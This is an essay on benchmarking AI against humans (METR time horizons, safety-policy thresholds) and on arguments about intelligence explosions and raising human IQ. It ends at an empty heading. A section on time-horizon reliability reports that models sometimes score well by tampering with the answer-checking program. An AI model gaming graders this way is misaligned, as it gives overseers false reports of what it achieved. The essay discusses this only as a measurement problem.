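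Some of this advice also applies to human-level benchmarks. If a benchmark published the full range of human results, readers could see whether a machine had beaten a typical person, most people or only the weakest. Reporting who took the test could also address Romero and colleagues' complaint about convenient samples.

### METR's time horizons

METR is a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. Its main measure doesn't ask whether a model is better than people. It uses people's working time as a scale of difficulty, and finds the point on that scale where the model starts to fail more often than it succeeds. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

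1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of several files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster.
2. People with relevant skills do the tasks while METR times them. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed. METR uses a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people. Where it has no such times, it estimates the length.
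3. The model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

- $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$.
- $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a half.
- $b$ is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the $h$ and $b$ that best fit the results. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 67 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 33 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The curve with $h$ at one hour and $b$ at 1 fits these results almost exactly. The model's 50 percent horizon is one hour, but its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes.

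The horizon is how long the task takes a person. A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in two minutes, or fail no matter how long it runs.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
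| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. This is a small change in a series that has grown more than two hundredfold.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people makes a machine's results easier to understand. Most people don't know what to make of a score of 70 percent on a programming test, but they can understand that a model usually manages tasks that take a person a few minutes and usually fails at tasks that take a day. The scale also remains useful after a machine equals a person on a particular test, as long as there are longer tasks to give it.

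### Why the series stops at 16 hours

METR has few long tasks. When it published *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the last value in the table is a lower bound.

The result is sensitive to small changes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that ten 16-hour tasks determine a model's horizon and that $b$ is 1. The formula gives a horizon of 24 hours if the model completes six of the tasks and 37 hours if it completes seven. If METR has overestimated how long the tasks take people, and they really take 8 hours, both figures should be halved.

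Cheating causes a similar problem. Models sometimes get a high mark without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that checks the answer. Suppose our model cheated on two of its seven successes. Its horizon is 37 hours if we count those two tasks as successes, 16 hours if we count them as failures, and about 27 hours if we leave them out. None of these choices is obviously right, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. In June 2026, METR said that its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

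How long a task takes also depends on who does it. The workers METR times are usually skilled but new to the code. In a small comparison on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. A manager might take an eight-hour horizon to mean an experienced employee's working day, and so think the model is much more useful than it is.

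METR uses a 50 percent success rate because it is the easiest point on the curve to estimate, but few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark that instead tests whether a model can answer 544 elementary questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. One such question is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model with a horizon of many hours could still be less reliable than a child on questions like these.

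### Thresholds for particular capabilities

Some people would rather drop "human-level" and ask directly about the capabilities that matter, such as whether a system can carry out a serious cyberattack or do most of the work in an industry. Their main argument is that a machine can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. Kasparov may well have judged positions better than Deep Blue, but Deep Blue searched well enough to beat him. KataGo plays superhuman Go even though it can fail to detect that a large ring of its stones is about to be captured.

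The same thing might happen with more important tasks. Scientists need good taste in choosing what to work on because they have time for only a few projects. A machine that can try hundreds of directions and discard the failures may need much less taste. So a machine's lack of some human ability is reassuring only if the machine needs that ability to do what we are worried about. If we wait until it matches people at everything, it may have become dangerous or replaced many workers years earlier.

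A machine can reach human level without having much effect. One more system as capable as an average researcher adds about as much to a field as one more researcher. Any larger effect would come from the system being cheap to run or easy to copy, and a human-level score doesn't measure either.

AI developers already use thresholds of this kind in their safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for several types of risk. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In the same week, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Both judgements can be right, but the one about cyberattacks is much more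 useful to someone who runs a power grid.

Someone has to think of a danger before they can write a threshold for it, whereas a broad comparison with people might reveal an ability that nobody was looking for. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders can't easily check the developer's judgement. In a system card from June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

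Thresholds still require a comparison with humans. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement describes a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Its High level for biology depends on how much a model helps people with only basic training. To test that, evaluators have to compare people who use the model with people who don't, so they need to recruit a suitable group and keep conditions otherwise the same for both halves. ARC Prize and METR have the same difficulties with their baselines.

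The best defence of "human-level" as a benchmark is that everyone more or less understands it. A voter or a legislator can see why it matters that a machine can do a person's job without knowing what a software exploit is. Human performance is also tied to paid work, and wages show what a task is worth and what a person charges to do it. A company deciding whether to hire another accountant can use that information, but it can't use a threshold for cyberattacks.

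Comparisons between machines and people are easier to defend when they are specific. People can check whether a machine is "as good as an accountant with five years' experience, at a tenth of the price". The case for using "human-level" alone is much weaker. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release should ask about particular dangers, and would learn little from the model's rank among human test-takers. An employer or an economist has more use for the human comparison, if it covers the whole job and includes the cost of checking the machine's work.

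## The argument that people cannot raise each other's IQ

A machine could match people at every paid job and still be unable to make itself more intelligent. Good's argument requires each machine to design one more intelligent than itself. Caplan and Chiang applied this idea to people, the intelligent beings we know best. If intelligence brings the ability to create more intelligence, very intelligent people should have some of that ability, but Caplan and Chiang think such people have none.

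### Caplan's post and Chiang's essay

Caplan's version of the argument is one paragraph in a short 2013 post on the economics site Econlib. He was commenting on a debate about superintelligence between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible at all. Caplan wrote that adults with high IQs don't usually get smarter over time, and that even people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to. He asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so even a creature that could raise its own intelligence would make smaller and smaller gains.

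A stable IQ is weaker evidence than it seems, because IQ is scored relative to people of the same age. If everyone improved equally at the test between 40 and 50, nobody's IQ would change. But intelligence researchers who found a way to make themselves smarter would overtake others their age, at least until the method spread, so this objection doesn't apply to Caplan's example of the researchers.

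Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in *The New Yorker* in March 2021, is a longer version. In recursive self-improvement, each improved system helps to produce the next improvement, and Chiang imagines what this would look like in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350. The person with an IQ of 350 would then solve the harder problem of raising someone's IQ from 350 to 400, and so on.

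Chiang sees no reason to think that intelligence works this way. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. He says they can't even make animals more intelligent. If raising someone's IQ were like solving a set of maths puzzles, we should at least see people solve the easy ones.

Chiang says that none of this proves an intelligence explosion impossible, and he doubts that anyone could prove that. He claims only that Good's argument doesn't give us a good enough reason to believe in one. He compares it to the medieval theologian Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from the definition of God as the greatest being we can imagine. Chiang thinks that defining an ultraintelligent machine likewise gives us no reason to expect that we can build one, and someone can reject either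 argument without claiming that its conclusion is false.

At the end of the essay, Chiang goes further and writes that human intelligence will never be "left far behind". He has other arguments, about compilers and about how civilization advances, but the argument from IQ can't support that claim. It supports only the modest conclusion that we have no good reason to expect human intelligence to be left far behind, which is different from having a good reason to rule it out.

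### What the argument assumes

People's failure to raise IQ doesn't lead directly to a conclusion about machines. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Very intelligent people have failed to raise anyone's intelligence, including their own.
2. They failed because they weren't intelligent enough, and not because they lacked access to the brain or the tools to change it.
3. A machine that tried to raise its own intelligence would face the same obstacles.
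4. People and machines belong on one scale of intelligence, so the experience of people at one level is a guide to machines at that level.
5. Low intelligence is easier to raise than high intelligence, so people who can't get someone from 70 to 100 give us no reason to expect success at 300.

It follows that we have little reason to expect an intelligent machine to raise its own intelligence.

Researchers can study how schooling, nutrition and training affect IQ to check whether people have failed to raise it. The other four claims are assumptions that Caplan and Chiang mostly leave unstated.

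Assuming that people failed to raise each other's IQ for lack of intelligence weakens the argument, because a more intelligent machine might then succeed. If they instead lacked access to the brain or tools for changing it, their failure shows very little about what intelligence can do. The argument would be much stronger if people had full access and good tools, and those with an IQ of 160 still did no better than those with 130.

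Chiang explains that he uses IQ for both people and machines, without endorsing it, because he thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion assume that a single number can capture intelligence. That is a fair way to criticize someone who does assume it. But the blogger cowtrix objects, in an early reply titled *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, that very few AI researchers do. Chalmers's version of the explosion, for example, needs only a capacity, such as programming ability, that helps to produce more of itself. Chiang's evidence about IQ doesn't count directly against that version, because people with high IQs might be bad at raising IQ but good at producing programming ability.

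### Access to the brain

The most obvious reply appeared under Caplan's post the day he published it. A commenter, jsalvatier, wrote that people with high IQs have no powerful way to change how their brains work, while a machine with access to its own source code would have one. Another commenter, Carl, pointed out that people can't genetically engineer themselves to be more intelligent, but programmers can already rewrite and extend software. Carl also noted that intelligent people do use the few methods they have, such as protecting their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency.

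Yampolskiy (2017) gives a good answer to this in *The Singularity May Be Near*, repeating his earlier argument that people already have access to their source code, since they can read DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. A machine might likewise be able to read every line of its own code without understanding how the code makes it intelligent.

However, Yampolskiy also lists easy editing among the advantages that might let a machine improve itself, because programmers can change code much faster than anyone can change DNA. Fast editing partly makes up for a lack of understanding. A programmer can often test a change to a small program the same day, undo it if the program gets worse, and try again hundreds of times without knowing exactly why the successful change worked. Someone who edited an embryo's DNA would have to wait years for an IQ test, and couldn't discard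 the failures, because they would be people. So people may have failed to improve on their DNA because the experiments are slow and mostly unethical, even if people are intelligent enough to learn from the results.

cowtrix adds that nobody can attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give an AI system more computing power. In cowtrix's view, this is the main "knob" for turning up a machine's intelligence, and developers can use it without understanding the network that results. Chiang had written that he wasn't sure we have many good candidates for such knobs.

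Comparing efforts to improve people and machines suggests that access to the thing being improved matters a great deal. Chiang says we should look for success at the low end, where the problems are easier. People have had that success with machines, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. The designers in both cases have ordinary human intelligence. If they can greatly improve machines but can't raise a person's IQ from 70 to 100, the difference must come from what they are working on and the tools they have for it. The failure with people is therefore weak evidence of how hard machines are to improve, though the improvement in machines doesn't show that a machine could do the same work on itself.

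Carl also argues that if people build a human-level machine, they will have done it through research that raises machine intelligence, so they may only have to continue that research a bit further to get a superintelligent one. This assumes that the methods don't stop working at about the human level. Chalmers admits that our ability to create intelligence could happen to run out at exactly that point, but finds this implausible.

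### Billions of brains

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a similar argument in a 2017 essay that Mind Matters (2018) quotes. He wrote that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He called this billions of trials, which is a large exaggeration, since hardly any of those people tried. He was writing only about individuals working alone, and expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually. But he thought those AIs would be no more able than we are to build something greater than themselves.

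In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people are too similar for the differences between them to show where the limits of intelligence lie. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no human can walk on the Moon. After three days of playing against itself, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero could beat the world's best Go players, and no person could have learned to do that alone.

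Carl had given a biological version of this argument under Caplan's post. Human intelligence varies with brain size, and a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the range we have observed. Many genetic variants also affect intelligence, and nobody has all the favourable ones, so a person who did would be much smarter than anyone we know of.

These are good reasons to think that the most intelligent human is nowhere near the limit, but they don't show that intelligence creates more intelligence. Chimpanzees did not design human beings, and people designed AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky's examples defeat Chollet's inference from human brains to all possible minds, but Chiang could accept them all and still say that nobody has given him a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

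### An IQ of 300

Chiang's ladder starts at an IQ of 300, which is (300 − 100)/15, or about 13.3, standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in 10<sup>40</sup> would have such an IQ. No population could be large enough to include someone of that rank, so the score has no clear meaning, and we can't say how much harder it would be to go from 300 to 350 than from 70 to 100.

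One of Caplan's readers raised this problem by asking what an IQ of 500 or a chess rating of 10,000 would mean. Chess ratings still have a meaning above the human range, because they depend on results against other players, who can be programs. A program rated 3500 should score about 98 percent of the points against a player rated 2800. IQs far above the human range have no similar meaning, because nobody knows what a person with an IQ of 300 could do that a person with an IQ of 250 couldn't.

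It also isn't obvious that lower levels are easier to raise than higher ones, which Chiang would have to assume if he replied that the exact numbers don't matter. Someone might have an IQ of 70 because of a genetic condition or an injury at birth, and raising it could mean repairing a brain that has already developed. Good's machine designs a new machine from scratch, which may well be easier, just as an engineer may find it easier to design a powerful new engine than to double the power of an old one. Each person in Chiang's ladder converts an existing person to a higher level, which is a different skill from the one in Good's argument.

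### The design function

Good's argument is about what a designer can create. Let $I$ be the designer's level of intelligence and $f(I)$ the highest level it can produce. Chalmers defines the same function for any capacity we can measure. An intelligence explosion requires $f(I)$ to be greater than $I$ for the first machine and each of its successors.

Chiang gives an example in which this fails. Perhaps a person with an IQ of 300 can raise other people only to 200, so that $f(300) = 200$. Giving everyone an IQ of 200 would be an amazing achievement, as he says, but nobody would get past 300 and the process would stop.

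This plateau might only exist at the lower levels. Suppose that $f(I) = 2I - 400$. A designer at 300 can still produce only 200, and one at 400 can produce only its equal. But a designer at 450 can produce 500, which can produce 600, which can produce 800. So even if we knew that $f(300)$ was 200, we couldn't rule out an explosion that began at a higher level, though someone would first have to reach that level in another way.

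If a designer with an IQ of 300 can produce one with an IQ of 350, as in Chiang's ladder, what happens next depends on how the gains change from one designer to the next. The table treats all steps on the scale as equal, which isn't true of IQ.

| Pattern | $f(I)$ | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains halve | $200 + I/2$ | 350 | 375 | 397 | 399.9 | Just under 400 |
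| Gains stay equal | $I + 50$ | 350 | 400 | 550 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Gains grow by a tenth | $1.1I + 20$ | 350 | 405 | 605 | 1,097 | 3,164 |
| Level grows by a sixth | $7I/6$ | 350 | 408 | 648 | 1,401 | 6,547 |

The first step is the same in every row. If a company announced that its model had designed a slightly better model, we would learn that $f(I)$ was greater than $I$ at one point, but not whether the process would stop at 400 or go past 6,000.

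cowtrix thinks Chiang's ladder sounds implausible mainly because its steps are so large. It is easier to imagine someone at 300 producing 301, and fifty such steps also lead to 350. It is true that small steps can be enough, but only if the later ones work as well as the first. If the first gain is 1 point and each gain is half the one before, the process never gets past 302.

Caplan expects the gains to shrink, because self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off. jsalvatier replied that even if the process has to stop, it might do so far above any level we would consider reasonable. If each gain is half the previous one, starting with a gain of 500 instead of 50 would lead to a final level of 1,300. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) says that a system whose gains halve each time will never more than double its intelligence, but this is true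 only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level.

Gains can also shrink forever without the total approaching a limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually exceeds any number. This is correct but not very useful for predicting an explosion, because the growth becomes very slow. If the gains are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on, going from 300 to 600 takes 227 steps, and reaching 1,300 takes about 272 million. With equal gains of 50, reaching 1,300 takes 20 steps.

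Counting the steps also doesn't show how long they would take. Raw scores on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade over much of the last century, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect. Hanson argued that such growth, together with cultural development, would lead to superintelligence even without self-improving machines. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that three points per decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years.

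### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a claim about the design function. It requires that if one designer is more intelligent than another by some ratio, the best system it can create is also more intelligent by at least that ratio. For $J$ greater than $I$,

$$\frac{f(J)}{f(I)} \ge \frac{J}{I}$$

In the table, 350 is a sixth more than 300, so the thesis requires a machine at 350 to be able to produce at least a sixth more than 350, or about 408. Only the last row meets this condition. Equal gains and gains that grow by a tenth do not, although the totals in both cases rise without limit. Refuting the proportionality thesis therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

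Chalmers's argument also works under the weaker condition that each machine exceeds its designer by at least some fixed amount. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller improvements could approach a limit, Chalmers replied that he had already assumed a minimum improvement. This answers the mathematical objection, but we still need a reason to believe that real machines would keep making improvements of that size.

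Which row describes a process also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, the gains in the last row would all be the same size. Chalmers accepts that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, and he wants a scale that agrees with our ordinary judgements about intelligence. Ranking a machine and its design is enough to tell whether the design is more intelligent, but telling whether the gains are shrinking requires measuring the distances between levels. IQ can't measure those distances because it only ranks people.

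As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence that later designers will do as well. Thorstad also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

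Thorstad also gives evidence that discoveries get harder. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at about the same rate because companies put far more money and people into the work. Falling productivity is therefore a good reason to doubt that gains will keep growing on their own, but it doesn't show that progress must slow while more researchers keep joining.

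The history of computing also suggests that a designer's intelligence is only part of what determines $f(I)$. The best machine that people can design has improved enormously since Turing's time, and few would say this is because people have become much more intelligent. They have better tools and can build on earlier discoveries. This weakens the argument from IQ, since people might learn to raise intelligence without becoming more intelligent first. It also weakens Good's argument, because a machine more intelligent than its designers wouldn't necessarily be a much better designer if it had only the same tools and knowledge.

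### Walsh's two points

Walsh expects machines to exceed human intelligence but doubts that an intelligence explosion will follow. One of his reasons is that human intelligence has no special place in the range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. People who predict an explosion often don't specify whether a machine has to pass the average person or the most intelligent one. Humans may be the only animals able to design intelligence, but Walsh thinks it begs the question to assume that they can design an intelligence good enough to start an explosion.

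Yampolskiy replies that the human level may be special because a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. But this was true of people long before anyone built a computer, and it isn't a measure of how well they can design minds. Walsh seems right that nothing in particular has to happen when a machine reaches human level.

His point also weakens the argument from IQ. If the human level is just one point in a long range, our inability to raise intelligence is evidence about that point. A designer might become able to improve on itself at a level slightly above ours, far above it or, if it has better access to its own workings, below it.

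Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but the speech recognition systems didn't improve deep learning, and people had to do that. People also find it much easier to learn a particular task than to become better at learning in general. Walsh says that raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful today as it was a century ago.

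Yampolskiy says this is probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He answers that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement is possible at all. The same answer applies to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which is better at everything by definition.

The answer works only for a machine that meets this strict definition. A machine that equals people on average might write excellent code and prove difficult theorems but be poor at choosing which experiments to run on its successor. Whether such a machine could improve itself depends on how good it is at AI research, which we can't infer from its average score or from anyone's IQ.

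## What attempts to raise intelligence have achieved

An extra year of school raises IQ, and so does iodized salt for people who don't get enough iodine. Caplan and Chiang's argument starts from the claim that people have never managed to raise anyone's intelligence, which is false if taken literally. But these gains in IQ may be small, may not last, and may not reflect gains in general ability.

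An IQ combines scores on several subtests, so a child who learns many new words can get a higher IQ without becoming better at anything else. A rise in the general factor, g, should improve the child's performance on nearly everything, and most of all on the tests that depend most on g.

### Schooling

People who spend longer in school have higher IQs, but this is partly because more intelligent children stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies that try to isolate the effect of schooling on IQ, covering 615,812 people.

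| Who the studies compared | IQ points per extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar test scores when young who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 | 63 |
| People who did and didn't have to stay longer because the law changed | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 | 10 |

One comparison based on a change in the law comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with municipalities switching at different times. Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used the tests that the military gave to nearly all men at about 19. They compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just introduced the reform with the change in those that hadn't, and estimated a gain of about 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling. The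 estimate assumes that the reform raised scores only by keeping teenagers in school longer. But the reform also introduced a standard curriculum, so part of the gain may come from what the schools taught.

The estimate of 5.2 points is the weakest evidence of lasting gains. It relies on cut-off dates for starting school, which can put children born a few weeks apart in different school years. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this type that followed the children into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of skills schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

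In the other two groups of studies, the gains last surprisingly well. Changes in the law had about the same estimated effect on people tested at 71 as on people tested at 18. Among people matched on earlier scores, the gain per year of schooling fell from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Multiplying these figures by ten would not reliably give the effect of ten more years, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up, and they expect each further year to bring less.

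Part of the apparent gain from higher education is probably a statistical error. Suppose two children both score 100 at age ten, but one was lucky that day and has a true level of 95, while the other was unlucky and has a true level of 105. The child with the higher true level is more likely to go to university and to do well on a test at 34. Researchers who compare people with equal childhood scores will then attribute to university a difference that already existed.

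Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues corrected for this in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), using data on 6,766 people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. The estimated gain fell from 0.87 to 0.42 points per year of higher education. At that rate, even ten years at university would add only about four points. The exact figure could easily change, because they had only one dataset and its adult test was 23 numeracy questions. But none of the studies of higher education in the earlier meta-analysis had corrected for the error, so they probably overestimate the effect too.

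### Specific skills or general ability

Psychologists distinguish crystallised tests, which depend on what someone has learned, from fluid tests, which require reasoning about new material. Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, compared the two in Sweden, where the military tested almost all men at about 18. Test dates were close to random after adjusting for a few factors, such as date of birth, so some men had spent more days in school than others when tested.

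Ten extra school days raised scores on tests of synonyms and technical comprehension by about 1 percent of a standard deviation. Over a 180-day school year, that comes to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 IQ points. Scores on tests of logic and spatial reasoning didn't rise with school days.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob did find gains on fluid tests, so the Swedish result may not hold for other ages or countries. But even gains on both types of test wouldn't show that g had risen, because schools might improve each skill separately. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested this on 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models:

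- Education raises g, which raises the scores on all the tests.
- Education raises g and also raises some of the scores directly.
- Education raises some of the scores directly and doesn't affect g.

The model in which education doesn't affect g fitted best. In it, education was directly linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a test of memory for stories, but not to the three tests of working memory.

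This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all three models fitted the data well and the first two found a statistically significant link between education and g. The researchers preferred the last model because it did best on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. They also acknowledged that schooling might have raised g in youth and that the gain might have disappeared by age 70. The later meta-analysis couldn't settle whether schooling raises g, because nearly all its studies had looked at separate tests. Schooling therefore produces a lasting gain in test scores, but we don't know whether it raises g, and the best direct test suggests that it doesn't.

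### Early-childhood programmes and fadeout

Programmes for young children have almost the opposite record, because at least one of them did raise g but the gain disappeared.

*How to Make a Young Child Smarter* (Protzko, Aronson and Blair, 2013) reviewed nearly every randomised trial that had tried to raise the intelligence of children up to kindergarten age. It found that early education, preschool, interactive reading with a child and giving infants certain fatty acids all raised IQ. *The environment in raising early intelligence* (Protzko, 2015) examined 39 trials with 7,584 children and found that the gains shrank after such programmes ended, which researchers call fadeout. *Latent Cognitive Effects from Cognitive Training in the Elderly* gives two to five years as the upper limit on how long the gains last.

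Researchers disagree about why the gains fade. Protzko found that the children in the programmes lost their advantage. They may not have forgotten what they had learned, since a child who keeps learning, but more slowly than others of the same age, will drop in IQ. Education Week (2016) reported that Drew Bailey and his colleagues analysed 67 programmes and found that the gains halved within a year and halved again in the next year or two. They attributed this to the children in the control groups, who had started to learn faster.

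It makes little difference to the argument from IQ who is right, because the control group shows how the children in the programme would have done without it. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* points out that once the control group has caught up, the children in the programme are where they would have been anyway. The researchers also examined about 85 trials of very different programmes, including some for adolescents, and found similar fadeout nearly everywhere. The size of the initial gain helped to predict how much would remain, but the type of programme was almost no help.

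Protzko tested whether the gains were in general ability (g) or whether children had only learned how to do well on the test. He used the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial with 985 children of low birth weight, some of whom were given an intensive, mentally demanding environment for their first three years. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*, the programme raised g at age three. Protzko had tested for measurement invariance, which makes it less likely that the programme had only made the questions easier for one group. He found no effect on g at ages five or eight.

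UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* reports Protzko's explanation that intelligence adapts to what the environment demands and goes back down when those demands drop. His trials covered only young children, so they can't show whether the same would happen to an adult.

Children can still benefit from a programme after their gain in IQ has faded. The Perry Preschool Project in Michigan in the 1960s raised children's IQs by about 11 points at age five, but nearly all of this gain disappeared within a few years. As adults, the participants still earned more and committed fewer crimes than the control group. Across 29 programmes with results for adults, the Education Next team found an average benefit of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. These programmes may therefore be worth paying for, but they haven't produced a large, permanent increase in intelligence.

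### Iodine, lead and a missing enzyme

The largest lasting gains come from protecting a developing brain from damage. A fetus needs thyroid hormones for its brain to develop normally, and the body needs iodine to make them. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2017), the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born before and after this change, in regions with too little iodine and regions with enough. They inferred differences in test performance from the men's assignments in the Second World War, because the army tended to send recruits with higher test scores to the air forces. They estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points for the most deficient quarter of the population. The figure is rough because the method is indirect, but it is several times the effect of a year of school.

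Lead has a smaller effect but harms children even at low levels. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies with 1,333 children in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005). An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 6.9 IQ points, and more than half of the loss occurred below 10 micrograms. The researchers could not ethically expose children to lead, so they had to adjust for differences between families.

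Removing the lead later doesn't seem to undo the harm. Walter Rogan and colleagues (2001) gave 780 toddlers with raised blood lead either a drug that removes it or a placebo. The drug lowered the children's blood lead, but three years later their IQs were no higher than those of the placebo group.

Phenylketonuria is an even more striking case of prevention. People with this inherited condition lack a working enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Without treatment they usually become severely intellectually disabled, but children who start a special diet in their first weeks usually have IQs in the normal range. In a sense, doctors routinely do more than raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, which Chiang said nobody could do. They can prevent the disability without understanding how a brain produces intelligence because they know exactly what goes wrong.

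These gains weaken Chiang's argument only slightly. Iodine, clean water and a special diet let children reach the intelligence they would have had without the deficiency, the poison or the faulty enzyme. They don't make a healthy child more intelligent, whereas Good's machine would have to improve on a design that already worked.

### Training working memory

People with better working memory tend to be better at reasoning, so training it seemed a promising way to make healthy adults more intelligent.

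In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that adults who trained their working memory improved more than untrained people on a reasoning test they hadn't practised. The training lasted up to about four weeks. Participants watched squares and listened to letters, and had to notice when either matched the one from several steps earlier. But the comparison group did no training, so the trained group may have done better because they were more motivated or expected to improve.

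Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on memory training. People got better at tasks much like the ones they had practised, but their reasoning did not convincingly improve compared with control groups that had spent the time on another activity. Ritchie and colleagues cite an earlier review with a similar result, and they think of education roughly as training in particular abilities. If they are right, the main reason schooling raises IQ scores and memory training does not is that schools teach so many things.

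### Rising scores across generations

The Flynn effect, at about three IQ points a decade, is larger than anything researchers have achieved on purpose, but the rate varies. Brinch and Galloway found about two points a decade among Norwegian men born from 1950 to 1958. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* gives about 1.4 points a decade for 11-year-olds.

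Three points a decade is 15 points over fifty years. The most deficient Americans gained about as much from iodised salt, but this gain was across a whole population, and people without any deficiency may have gained too. If g had risen by this much, the claim that nobody can raise intelligence would be very hard to defend.

The evidence is against that. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, who concluded that scores have tended to rise most for the abilities least closely related to g. Longer schooling may explain part of the rise, which would fit this pattern if schooling mostly improves specific skills. The gain of 3.7 points per extra year of school under the Norwegian reform equals about 18 years of the national trend.

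### Choosing among embryos

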